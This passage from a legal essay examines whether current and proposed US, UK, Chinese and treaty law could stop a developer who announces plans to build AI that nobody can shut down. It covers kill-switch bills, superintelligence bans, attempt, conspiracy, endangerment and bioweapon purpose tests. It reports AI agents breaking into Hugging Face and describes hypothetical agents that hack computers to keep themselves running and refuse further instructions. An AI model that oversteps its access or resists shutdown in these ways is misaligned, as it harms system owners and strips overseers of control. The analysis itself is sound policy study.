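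The sponsors' summary specifies no mental element for the completed offence. American courts usually require one even when a federal criminal statute does not mention one. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the government prosecuted a man for owning an unregistered machine gun. He said he had not known his rifle could fire automatically. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he did know, partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison and Congress had probably not meant to punish people that severely for an innocent mistake.

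A maximum sentence of 20 years would give a court even more reason to require knowledge. The court would probably want proof that a developer knew what his system could do, but not that he wanted humanity to lose power. Oddly, the warning executive would be at more risk of prosecution than the lone developer, even though he wants an agent that nobody can stop and she does not. He has only a few rented servers and an agent of modest ability, so he would likely escape the ban on superintelligence. Her company might actually build a superintelligence, and she has told interviewers that she knows it could escape.

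Sanders cites warnings like hers as a reason for the bill. He told reporters that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He treats their remarks as admissions of danger and would stop that work whether or not they mean well.

None of this would apply to the advocate, because she builds nothing and a ban on developing and deploying a system doesn't cover essays in favour of it.

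### A duty to keep an off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower and describes the founder's plan almost exactly. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Under the bill, companies that build the most powerful AI would always have to be able to slow their systems down, pause them or turn them off, according to the announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

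A proposed bipartisan bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the power applies in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company would pay up to $2 million a day for lacking a working kill switch and up to $20 million a day for failing to obey a shutdown order.

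Suppose the founder has $300 million and his model is large enough for the bill to cover it. At the maximum rate, the fine for having no kill switch would use up his money in 150 days. If the government then ordered him to shut the model down and he didn't, he would run out in 15 days. He could reply that he can't obey because nobody can switch the model off, but a judge is unlikely to have much sympathy, since the founder deliberately built it that way and boasted about it.

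A company that failed to build a required shutdown mechanism would break the rule whether it forgot the mechanism or left it out on principle. A public declaration of intent would mainly help the government identify which developers to investigate.

The bill would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, so no one can say yet whether an unfinished model would count. The lone developer would probably fall outside the law because he has not trained a powerful model of his own.

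Moran said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", and described the bill as a way to make sure people can still control it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, supported the bill because "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. That was true of American law in July 2026 and was still true in early December.

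### Testing, guidelines and licences

Other bills would have the government study the danger before deciding what to prohibit. The most developed is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Developers would have to give the programme information about their systems on request, including details of training and model architecture. The version of the text on Congress.wiki sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying, whereas the Kill Switch Act sets maximum fines.

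The programme would include tests in which experts try to break a system's safeguards at least as aggressively as real attackers do. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the department would also plan how to contain dangerous systems and examine options for the most extreme cases, including nationalisation.

According to the summary on Congress Docket, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation, superhuman performance across domains, and the potential for a system to modify itself to get around human control. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI behaves contrary to human instructions or oversight, or subverts them. This definition has the same weakness as the "evading" language in SB 53. If the founder instructs his model to accept no further instructions and it obeys, it has followed human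 instructions. He still could not lawfully deploy the model without cooperating with the programme, whose testers would presumably notice that it no longer accepts instructions.

A draft from the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, contains a similar evaluation programme. The Stop Rogue AI Act would require less. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on the same day in September that Sanders and Casar announced their bill. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, to publish guidelines on how organisations can deploy AI agents safely. Common Dreams notes that the guidelines would be voluntary, so a developer who has announced that he wants a rogue agent could ignore them.

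New York also has a licensing bill, which the legislature has not enacted. The *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act*, as published by LegiPlex, would require developers to register and license high-risk advanced systems and would prohibit developing or operating certain kinds of AI.

### Capability, conduct and intent

The Sanders–Casar ban depends on what a system can do. The Kill Switch Act uses capability to decide which developers it covers, but a developer violates it by failing to keep a shutdown mechanism or failing to use it when the government says to. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also punish conduct, mostly failures to publish, report or tell the truth. The EU AI Act requires companies to reduce risk as well as describe it, but it too regulates conduct, not intent.

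Intent plays only a minor part in these laws. SB 53 covers a developer who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, but that intent concerns only the amount of computation. The Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model for a negligent breach as well as an intentional one. The EU ban on manipulative AI applies to systems with the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour, so proof of the effect is enough. Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that efforts to build a successor to humanity should be a crime, but none of these laws makes them one.

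Lawmakers have good reasons not to base rules on intent. A model that escapes by accident can do as much damage as one whose developer deliberately let it escape, and a developer could avoid a law against declared intent by keeping quiet. The weakness of a capability rule is that someone has to measure the capability. Regulators can count training operations fairly easily, but the count is a poor measure of what a model can do and doesn't show whether anyone can turn it off. A duty to maintain a kill switch seems the best fit for uncontrollable AI, because an inspector can test the switch without deciding whether the model is smarter than people or what its developer privately wants.

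### Objections to a ban

Critics of a superintelligence ban say it would hurt the United States without stopping anyone else. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* presents the case made by Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. Castro, who wrote before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, calls a ban "unilateral disarmament" in a race that will decide economic and military power. He also thinks a ban would be unenforceable, because superintelligence is an evolving body of knowledge and not a single product. The United States can't control research in other countries, and he thinks it could no more outlaw computational reasoning than mathematics. He would prefer incident reporting, audits of high-risk systems and penalties for companies that cause harm.

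President Donald Trump shares the concern about a race. He told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and again opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Some people in the technology industry have told Casar that they object to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill addresses this by making such agreements official US policy and using export controls to hold back countries that don't join. That would help only if China agreed, and American companies would have to stop before anyone knew whether it would. Casar also argues that no other industry is allowed to set its own limits based on how much risk it will tolerate, and that AI is less regulated than "the average food truck". He has stressed that the pause would not cover all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology.

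The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it sounds. Governments can't stop people from thinking about nuclear physics, but they restrict who may enrich uranium, and can enforce this because enrichment takes large, conspicuous equipment. Training a frontier model takes large data centres and a lot of electricity, so a government could find most of the people doing it. The comparison gets stronger as the cost of training falls, or if a developer can make an unstoppable agent from a model somebody else has released, and a computing threshold does little about either case.

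Some critics agree that superintelligence is dangerous but dislike the bill's remedy. Steinhauser, who praised the Kill Switch Act, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". The bill also has supporters inside the AI industry. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who expected superintelligence to turn out either very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and spoke for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the present path.

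### What happens in January

Cappelletti thought the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any federal bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, but they will have to start over, and they may change the definitions, as Sanders and Casar have already done once. New York's legislative session also ends with the year, so its licensing bill would have to start over too.

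Congress might repeal or override SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a 269-page discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) that would override some state AI laws as part of a federal framework. If Congress displaced the state reporting rules without adopting something like the Kill Switch Act, American developers could have fewer legal duties concerning loss of control than they do now.

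## Criminal charges before any harm is done

Without a ban on the AI itself, a prosecutor who wants to stop a developer before anyone gets hurt has to use general criminal law. Attempt, conspiracy and solicitation are inchoate offences, which a person can complete before any harm occurs. Each requires a further crime that the defendant tried to commit, agreed to commit or asked someone else to commit. Reckless endangerment requires no further crime, because it punishes putting others in danger.

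### What counts as an attempt

The Model Penal Code's attempt provision, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, sets out three ways to commit an attempt. One is to do something that would be a crime if the facts were as the person believes them to be. Another, for crimes that consist of causing a result such as a death, is to do something that the person wants or expects to cause that result without further action on their part. The third is to take a "substantial step" in a course of conduct that the person plans to end in the crime.

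A lone developer who released an agent expecting it to kill people would have nothing left to do, so the rule about results would cover him. The founder is still building, so a prosecutor would have to show that the founder had taken a substantial step toward the crime.

The prosecutor would also have to name the crime the founder was trying to commit, such as murder or breaking into computers. Building an AI without an off switch wouldn't count because it isn't a crime, even if the founder thinks it is and works in secret to avoid arrest.

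Attempt also requires a more culpable state of mind than some completed crimes do. If the founder recklessly released a model, he might be guilty of manslaughter if it killed somebody, but he would not be guilty of attempted manslaughter if it killed nobody. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission, in commentary on a draft code for Washington, uses the term "mens rea elevation" for the rule that an attempt requires the defendant to have intended the result or been practically certain of it, whatever the completed crime requires. Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal Attempt* has a similar rule, under which the step must be "intended or known to cause such a result". Most developers who worry about their own AI think only that it might kill people, which doesn't meet this standard.

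A step is substantial only if it strongly corroborates the criminal purpose. The Code's examples include lying in wait for a victim, scouting the scene, and possessing materials that are specially designed for the crime or have no lawful use in the circumstances. If the founder did want to kill people, hiring engineers would be weak evidence of it, because thousands of companies hire engineers. Buying computing power would not be much stronger evidence, since the same chips can train a translation program. A general training run is also ambiguous, but one that rewarded the model for finding ways to poison a city's water would be strong evidence. Releasing the model for that purpose would almost certainly be a substantial step.

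A developer's public declaration could help prove his purpose, but his conduct must also support it. Deleting the shutdown code is evidence of a purpose to lose control of the model, but not of a purpose to kill.

The Code also provides a defence for a defendant who voluntarily and completely abandons the crime before it succeeds, but not for one who stops because the police are getting close.

### Breaking into computers

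The most plausible target crime today is computer intrusion. An agent that needs new machines to keep running can legally rent them or illegally break into them. A developer who announces that his agent will take whatever computers it needs has announced a plan to commit a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers attempts and conspiracies as well as successful intrusions.

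In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Morris had wanted to expose weak security, not to cause damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that his intent to access the computers without permission was enough. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites the case as guidance for AI agents because the program kept spreading without any direction from Morris.

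Cohen and her colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, also point to a part of the Act that applies when someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They think a company could be reckless if it deliberately disabled a model's safeguards and left it connected to outside networks. However, the access itself must still be intentional, and no court has decided whose intent matters when an AI agent breaks in on its own.

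This makes it hard to prosecute OpenAI for the Hugging Face intrusion, in which its agents took about 17,000 actions in under two days. A writer for Above the Law thought in July 2026 that the company and its staff had "a very good case" that they were not criminally responsible. OpenAI had not wanted its agents to break into anything. The lone developer couldn't make that argument if he had designed his agent to break into computers whenever its money ran out.

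A developer who tells an agent only to stay alive, and suspects that it will break the law to do so, is somewhere in between. Lawyers at Mishcon de Reya expect the next company in OpenAI's position to find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen what happened. That would help a prosecutor prove recklessness about damage, but it would not by itself prove that the developer intended an intrusion. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives prosecutors some encouragement to test the point, because it tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally.

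### When the plan could never have worked

In most places, a developer charged with an attempt can't defend himself by showing that his software was incapable of what he sincerely tried to do. Pyare Shivpuri thought he was handling smuggled illegal drugs, but the packages contained snuff or a similar harmless plant material. In 1986 the House of Lords upheld his conviction for an attempted drug offence, because he would have committed the full crime if the facts had been as he believed.

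The Model Penal Code takes the same approach. If the lone developer releases an agent that he believes will kill thousands of people, he can be guilty of attempted murder even if the agent fails immediately. However, the Code lets a judge reduce or dismiss a charge when the attempt was so unlikely to succeed that neither the conduct nor the defendant is a danger to the public. In 2023, the anonymous maker of ChaosGPT told an agent running on GPT-3.5 to destroy humanity. Even if he had meant it, a judge would probably have reduced or dismissed an attempt charge under this provision.

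New Jersey law is more favorable to defendants. Under the model jury instructions from New Jersey Courts, jurors decide whether the defendant took a substantial step under the circumstances "as a reasonable person would believe them to be". A developer who used GPT-3.5 in 2023 could argue that a reasonable person would not have expected it to destroy anything. This defense is getting weaker as AI improves. By 2026, several companies' models had broken into real businesses, so a reasonable person might well believe that an agent could do serious damage.

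### Agreeing to a crime, or asking for one

Prosecutors can charge conspiracy earlier than attempt. The offence is essentially an agreement with at least one other person to commit a crime. Many American statutes also require an overt act, but that act can be minor and legal, such as renting an office. According to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, prosecutors must show that each defendant knowingly joined the agreement and specifically intended the crime to take place.

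If the founder's plan were a crime, proving an agreement would be easy, because he announced the plan and engineers who joined afterwards presumably knew about it. The lone developer has nobody to conspire with. An agreement with his own agent would hardly count, since the agent isn't a legal person.

People who supply the founder with chips or money would be harder to convict. Just Security compares two cases. In 2014 the Justice Department charged FedEx with conspiring to distribute controlled drugs, because it kept shipping packages for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. The government dropped the case four days into the trial. Prosecutors had much more success against the managers of Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution. Backpage's staff had edited the advertisements to disguise them and taught customers how to get past the site's own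 moderators. A cloud company that rents machines to the founder on its usual terms is more like FedEx, but it would start to resemble Backpage if it helped him hide the machines from investigators.

The Justice Department took a similar view of programmers in August 2025. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said in a speech about digital assets that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". People who contribute to open-source agents can take more reassurance from this than someone who has publicly described an illegal purpose for the code.

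Solicitation requires even less than conspiracy, because nobody has to agree. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits it by asking or encouraging someone else to engage in specific criminal conduct, with the purpose that they do it. The advocate's essays don't meet this definition, because she argues that AI should succeed humanity but doesn't ask anyone to do a particular thing, and building a successor is not a crime. If it became one, a job advertisement for engineers to build it would fit the definition better than an essay would. Federal solicitation law is narrower and covers only felonies that involve physical force against people or property.

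### Reckless endangerment

Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* uses almost the same words. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the defendant meant to hurt anyone or that anyone was hurt.

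The AI researcher David Krueger, who is not a lawyer, has asked whether it is already illegal to build AI that could go rogue and kill people, and his answer is "yes and no". He compares AI companies to builders who use poor materials in a bridge, people who fire guns towards places where others may be, and owners who fail to restrain a dangerous pet. He thinks a prosecutor could strengthen the comparison by citing suicides and murders that chatbots have already encouraged.

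Krueger also reports that people who know the law better than he does were pessimistic when he asked them. As he understands it, American law tends to stop people from repeating roughly the same behaviour that has killed before, rather than act on speculation about what might kill. The difficulty is deciding what counts as the same. A reckless van chase is clearly similar enough to a reckless car chase, but nobody has died because an AI system escaped its makers' control. Krueger thinks such a case would be highly unusual but winnable if the facts about AI became widely known and accepted.

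One weakness of the bridge comparison is that AI has few settled standards. Engineers know how poor steel fails and have written standards for it, so a jury can see how far a builder has departed from them. But the founder would be easier to prosecute than the companies Krueger has in mind, because he deliberately gave up the ability to shut his model down, which the large laboratories at least say they want.

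Prosecutors have found it hard to prove that a manufacturer was criminally reckless, even after people have died. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the defect and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted the company.

By contrast, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder in a case that fits Krueger's comparison with a dangerous pet. She and her husband kept two huge dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 incidents, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them. She kept walking them without muzzles until they killed a neighbour. Just Security concludes that an AI developer would probably have to ignore similarly specific and repeated warnings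 to face similar liability, and rates the present risk of prosecution as low.

New York's felony version of endangerment has stricter requirements. According to the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*, the defendant must create a "grave risk of death" in circumstances that show a "depraved indifference to human life". A founder who thinks his AI will cure diseases is hardly indifferent to human life, even if he is badly wrong.

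Krueger suggests a case might do better abroad, perhaps in Canada, and one Canadian precedent supports him. Thornton donated blood to the Red Cross knowing that he had HIV. Screening caught the blood before anyone received it, but the courts upheld his conviction for endangering the public. Ontario's Court of Appeal reasoned that when the possible harm is catastrophic, even a very small chance of it can endanger the public. People make a similar argument about AI extinction risk. But doctors knew exactly how infected blood could kill a patient, and the Canadian offence also requires an unlawful act or the breach of a legal duty. A prosecutor would have to find a duty that the founder had broken.

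### Britain's law on preparing for terrorism

English law normally requires more for an attempt than the Model Penal Code does. The defendant must have done something "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Gullefer* (1990), a man who had bet on a greyhound that was losing jumped onto the track to stop the race, hoping that the bookmaker would have to return his stake. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted theft because he had not yet started on the theft itself, as he still had to go and ask for the money.

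Terrorism is an exception. Under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, a person who intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, is guilty if he engages in "any conduct" in preparation, even if he hasn't chosen a target. The maximum sentence is life in prison.

The table shows how each rule might apply to the founder's acts, assuming prosecutors have proved he meant to use the model for a terrorist killing. No court has ruled on such a case, so the entries are estimates.

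| | Substantial step (Model Penal Code) | More than merely preparatory (England) | Preparing terrorism (section 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring engineers | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Buying computing power | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Training the model to kill | Probably | Possibly | Yes |
| Releasing it to kill | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Section 5 covers almost any act, but only if it is done for certain purposes. British law defines terrorism as using or threatening certain kinds of serious harm, including endangering life and seriously disrupting an electronic system. The action must be intended to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause and, unless it involves guns or explosives, to influence a government or intimidate the public.

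Successionism could count as an ideological cause, but the founder isn't trying to frighten the public or change government policy. He wants to build a machine that nobody can turn off, and he may believe that everyone will be grateful for it. Section 5 would fit a developer who threatened to release an unstoppable agent unless the government gave AI systems legal rights.

China's Criminal Law is broader as written. Article 22 punishes people who prepare tools or create the conditions for a crime, whether or not it involves terrorism, although courts can reduce or waive the penalty. The founder's hiring and purchases could therefore count as preparation, but prosecutors would still need to show which crime he was preparing for.

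### The case against the founder

Suppose a prosecutor in a state that follows the Model Penal Code charges the founder with attempted murder. His company has hired engineers, rented chips and started training. The prosecutor plays the announcement that the model will have no off switch, and an engineer testifies that the founder ordered her to remove the shutdown code.

All this proves that he wanted to lose control of the model. To convict him, the jury would also have to find that he wanted someone to die or believed that someone would. He testifies that he expects the model to be kinder than people are, and nothing in the evidence contradicts him. The charge fails on the mental element, so the jury doesn't have to decide whether training was a substantial step.

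Now suppose investigators find a message in which he tells a colleague that the model's first job will be to design and release a deadly virus. The mental element is now met. If his engineers have been training the model for that job, their work strongly corroborates the plan, and it doesn't matter that the model might never have succeeded. He could well be convicted, but mainly because of the message, with the missing off switch only making the plan worse.

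Without that message, the prosecutor might try reckless endangerment. She would have to prove that he knew of a substantial risk of death or serious injury. His announcement doesn't prove this, because he could have been sincerely and foolishly optimistic. A memo from his own safety staff warning that the model might kill people would be much stronger evidence, particularly if he had replied that he didn't care. She could then argue that the risk was unjustifiable, since he had refused a fairly obvious precaution on principle.

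The prosecutor's biggest problem would be showing that anyone was in danger, because the model is unfinished and unreleased. Although the statute includes the words "may place", Pennsylvania courts have generally required an actual present ability to inflict harm, so pointing an unloaded gun at someone is not enough. She could reply that models have escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did, but those agents broke into computers and didn't physically injure anybody. A charge brought before release would probably fail. A later charge might succeed if the founder released a model capable of killing people after reading the memo, but the maximum sentence in Pennsylvania would be two years.

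If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence and punish attempts as well as completed violations, building the system would itself be the target crime. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the founder was trying to build a system powerful enough for the ban to cover, not that he wanted anyone to die. The announcement about the off switch wouldn't show that, because a weak model can lack an off switch too. A pitch to investors promising a machine that will outperform people at nearly everything would be much better evidence.

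His acts would also be stronger evidence of an attempt. Training an AI is only an early stage of a murder plot, but it is most of the work of building a superintelligence. A court would probably treat a large training run as a substantial step, and might treat ordering the chips as one. He would still be guilty if his methods could never have produced a superintelligence, as long as he believed that they could. The ban could therefore send the head of a failing start-up to prison because he believed his company's false claims that it could build one.

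The ban might also make endangerment easier to prove. The founder could no longer easily argue that the benefits justified his risk, because Congress would have decided otherwise. But the prosecutor would have little reason to charge a misdemeanour when she could bring a charge that carries 20 years.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Prosecutors have started to test whether general criminal law applies to AI companies, but so far only after people have died. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) describes chat logs in which the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest and how many victims it would take to get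 media attention.

Uthmeier's theory is that OpenAI may have helped to commit the crime. Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally responsible for it. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). His office demanded OpenAI's policies on users who threaten to harm others, charts showing who ran the company, and its public statements and media interviews about the shooting. He told reporters that the state was entering "uncharted territory" (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*).

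In April the office widened its inquiry to include the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* described the criminal investigation as ongoing in September. Uthmeier is also suing OpenAI. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026), a report on a new filing in that civil case on 29 September, still referred only to possible criminal charges.

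The aiding theory is difficult for the same reason the FedEx case was. Aiding a crime usually requires the purpose of helping it succeed, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen. Uthmeier seems to understand that he needs evidence about individuals. In September he asked, "What designs? What intentionality was there?" and how aware executives had been of the crimes. A declared intent to build uncontrollable AI wouldn't answer those questions.

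### Whether companies should face a new offence

Uthmeier has also proposed changing the law so that he wouldn't need to prove such a purpose. He told reporters in September that he would ask Florida's legislature for criminal penalties against companies whose AI products take part in crimes. He admitted that "you can't lock up a company", but suggested heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and possibly a suspension of business in the state. Nobody had drafted the bill yet, and the next regular session begins in March 2027. CBS News reported that it would target companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. If the final wording required control at the time of the crime, the law might not cover a developer who had deliberately given up control.

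*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a new offence. American law holds a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. English law holds it responsible mainly for crimes by its senior managers. Both require a person with a guilty mind, and there may not have been one in the Hugging Face case. Slabe thinks damages are inadequate because they move money between two parties without declaring that anybody did wrong. Hugging Face did not sue. A criminal court could condemn the company, order it to withdraw a model and supervise its reforms.

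The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would solve the problem by treating a company's AI as an employee. Slabe objects that this would ignore how careful the company had been, and that a court would have to infer a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful behaviour, which may be hard to prove. Under Slabe's own proposal, prosecutors would have to show that an AI system had caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, even if only internally. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

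The founder would find this defence almost impossible to use after publicly saying he had rejected an off switch. His declaration would matter more here than in the attempted murder case because it would be evidence about his precautions, and whether he wanted people to die would not matter. But Slabe's offence applies only after serious harm has occurred, so a prosecutor could not use it to stop the founder beforehand, though it would deter him if he believed his model might cause harm. It also applies only to companies, so it would not cover the lone developer.

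A critic could reply that a criminal offence must define the wrong it punishes. Slabe models his offence on a British law that punishes large organisations for failing to prevent fraud, but under that law prosecutors must first prove that somebody committed fraud. Slabe drops this requirement so that nobody has to fit an AI system's behaviour into the definition of a human crime. A company would have to prevent every kind of serious harm its AI might cause, including kinds nobody has thought of yet, and would learn only at trial whether a jury considered its precautions reasonable.

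American constitutional law also requires fair warning. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. The Court also said that laws under which juries judge the risk of a defendant's actual conduct are generally acceptable. Ordinary endangerment laws are therefore probably safe from this objection, and so is an offence like Slabe's that requires actual harm. A law against building AI that "might be dangerous" would be more vulnerable, especially if the jury had to estimate the risk from an unfinished model. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by making it a crime to knowingly train a powerful model without a working way to shut it down. The founder would know in advance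 what he had to build, and a prosecutor could charge him before he released anything.

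## Weapons and research rules that depend on purpose

A legislature could punish a founder who declares an intent to build uncontrollable AI, without punishing every company whose safeguards fail, by making the crime depend on the developer's purpose. Weapons law has used this kind of purpose test for about fifty years. For example, a chemist may lawfully extract ricin, a poison found in castor beans, to study how it kills cells, but extracting it to poison someone counts as making a biological weapon.

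### The two weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and 185 states have joined it. Its drafters had to ban germ weapons without banning vaccines, which often require the same germs. As the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) explains in *Biological Weapons Convention*, they therefore made states promise never to develop or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A government may keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, but it would have difficulty justifying a tonne.

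The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses an even broader definition. The text published by OPCW, the organisation that carries out the treaty, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. That includes chlorine and many medicines. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research, medicine or riot control, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The treaty lists particular chemicals only so that inspectors know what to verify. A new, unlisted poison is still a weapon if somebody makes it to kill people in a war.

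The reference to quantity helps inspectors a lot, because they can measure how much of a chemical a laboratory holds even though they can't observe what the chemical is for. If a laboratory has enough nerve agent to fill artillery shells, inspectors don't have to accept its claim that the agent is for research.

Both treaties bind governments, which must then pass laws that bind everyone else. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 repeats the treaty's test almost word for word and sets a maximum sentence of life in prison.

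### What an American prosecutor must prove

The American equivalent is section 175 of the federal criminal code. Under the text in OpenJurist's *18 USC 175*, a person who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon", or attempts, threatens or conspires to do so, can go to prison for life. The statute defines that phrase to include having the agent for anything other than protection, genuine research or another peaceful purpose. The prosecutor must prove that the purpose wasn't peaceful, but doesn't have to identify a target or a plan of attack.

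A lesser offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, covers anyone who knowingly possesses an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies in the circumstances. The jury compares the material with the defendant's explanation and doesn't need to work out what the defendant wanted. Agents still in their natural environment are exempt, so a gardener can grow castor plants.

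Jeff Levenderis of Akron, Ohio, was convicted of both offences largely because of what he said. While ill in a nursing home, he told a friend that a coffee can in his freezer contained ricin, and the friend called the fire department. According to Justia's *United States v. Levenderis* (2015), he first told the FBI that the can held ant poison and that he had been joking about the ricin. Later, with his lawyer present, he admitted that it was weaponised ricin and that he had thought about using it in a suicide plan, to threaten his cousin or to kill his stepfather. The appeal court's opinion, also on Justia, puts the amount at 35.9 grams, enough to kill more than 250 people.

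The judge gave him six years, less than the sentencing guidelines recommended, because he was too ill to carry out an attack even if he intended one, Courthouse News reported. His illness did not affect his guilt.

A defendant can be convicted even if no real toxin was involved. Cheng Le tried to buy ricin on a hidden online market and wrote of selling "death pills" to buyers who were lining up. The seller was an undercover FBI agent, and the pills contained no ricin. A jury still convicted him of attempting to acquire a toxin for use as a weapon, and his appeal failed (*United States v. Le*, 2018, Midpage).

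Both men argued that Congress had not meant a weapons law to cover private, local crimes. They relied on *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which a microbiologist had spread irritating chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of a woman who was pregnant by the microbiologist's husband. The woman suffered a minor thumb burn, and prosecutors charged the microbiologist under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Supreme Court held that the statute did not apply. Chief Justice Roberts noted that, on the government's reading, a parent who thought about poisoning the family goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. *Bond* illustrates how a purpose test with no minimum level of danger can cover trivial acts. The appeal courts nevertheless upheld the ricin convictions.

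### Steve Kurtz's bacteria

Investigators can also badly misjudge a purpose. In 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor at the University at Buffalo, woke to find his wife had died of heart failure. The police who came to his home noticed petri dishes and reported them, and agents from a terrorism task force raided the house, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Artist's show takes on his prosecution*.

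The dishes and laboratory equipment belonged to an exhibit about genetically modified food. Kurtz also owned books about anthrax and germ warfare, which he was using for another art project, according to an article republished by the University at Buffalo. The bacteria and books probably looked alarming to an investigator who had already begun to suspect bioterrorism.

Kurtz explained what everything was for. Prosecutors brought no weapons charge, but in June 2004 they charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, which were harmless and worth $256 (CAA News, *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed*, 2008). A judge dismissed the indictment in April 2008, and the government didn't appeal. Even if every allegation in the indictment were true, Kurtz would have committed no crime (eipcp, *Artist cleared of all charges in precedent-setting case*, 2008).

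According to Opinio Juris' *The Collapse of the “Bioterror” Case Against Dr. Steven Kurtz* (2008), Robert Ferrell, the geneticist who had supplied the bacteria, was seriously ill, had three strokes during the proceedings and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour before the case against Kurtz collapsed.

Section 175 probably protected Kurtz from the most serious charge, because an art exhibit is a peaceful purpose and harmless bacteria are a poor weapon, but it couldn't protect him from the investigation. When a crime depends on purpose, investigators have a reason to look at what a suspect reads and believes, which is likely to harm unusual people.

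### Teaching people to build weapons

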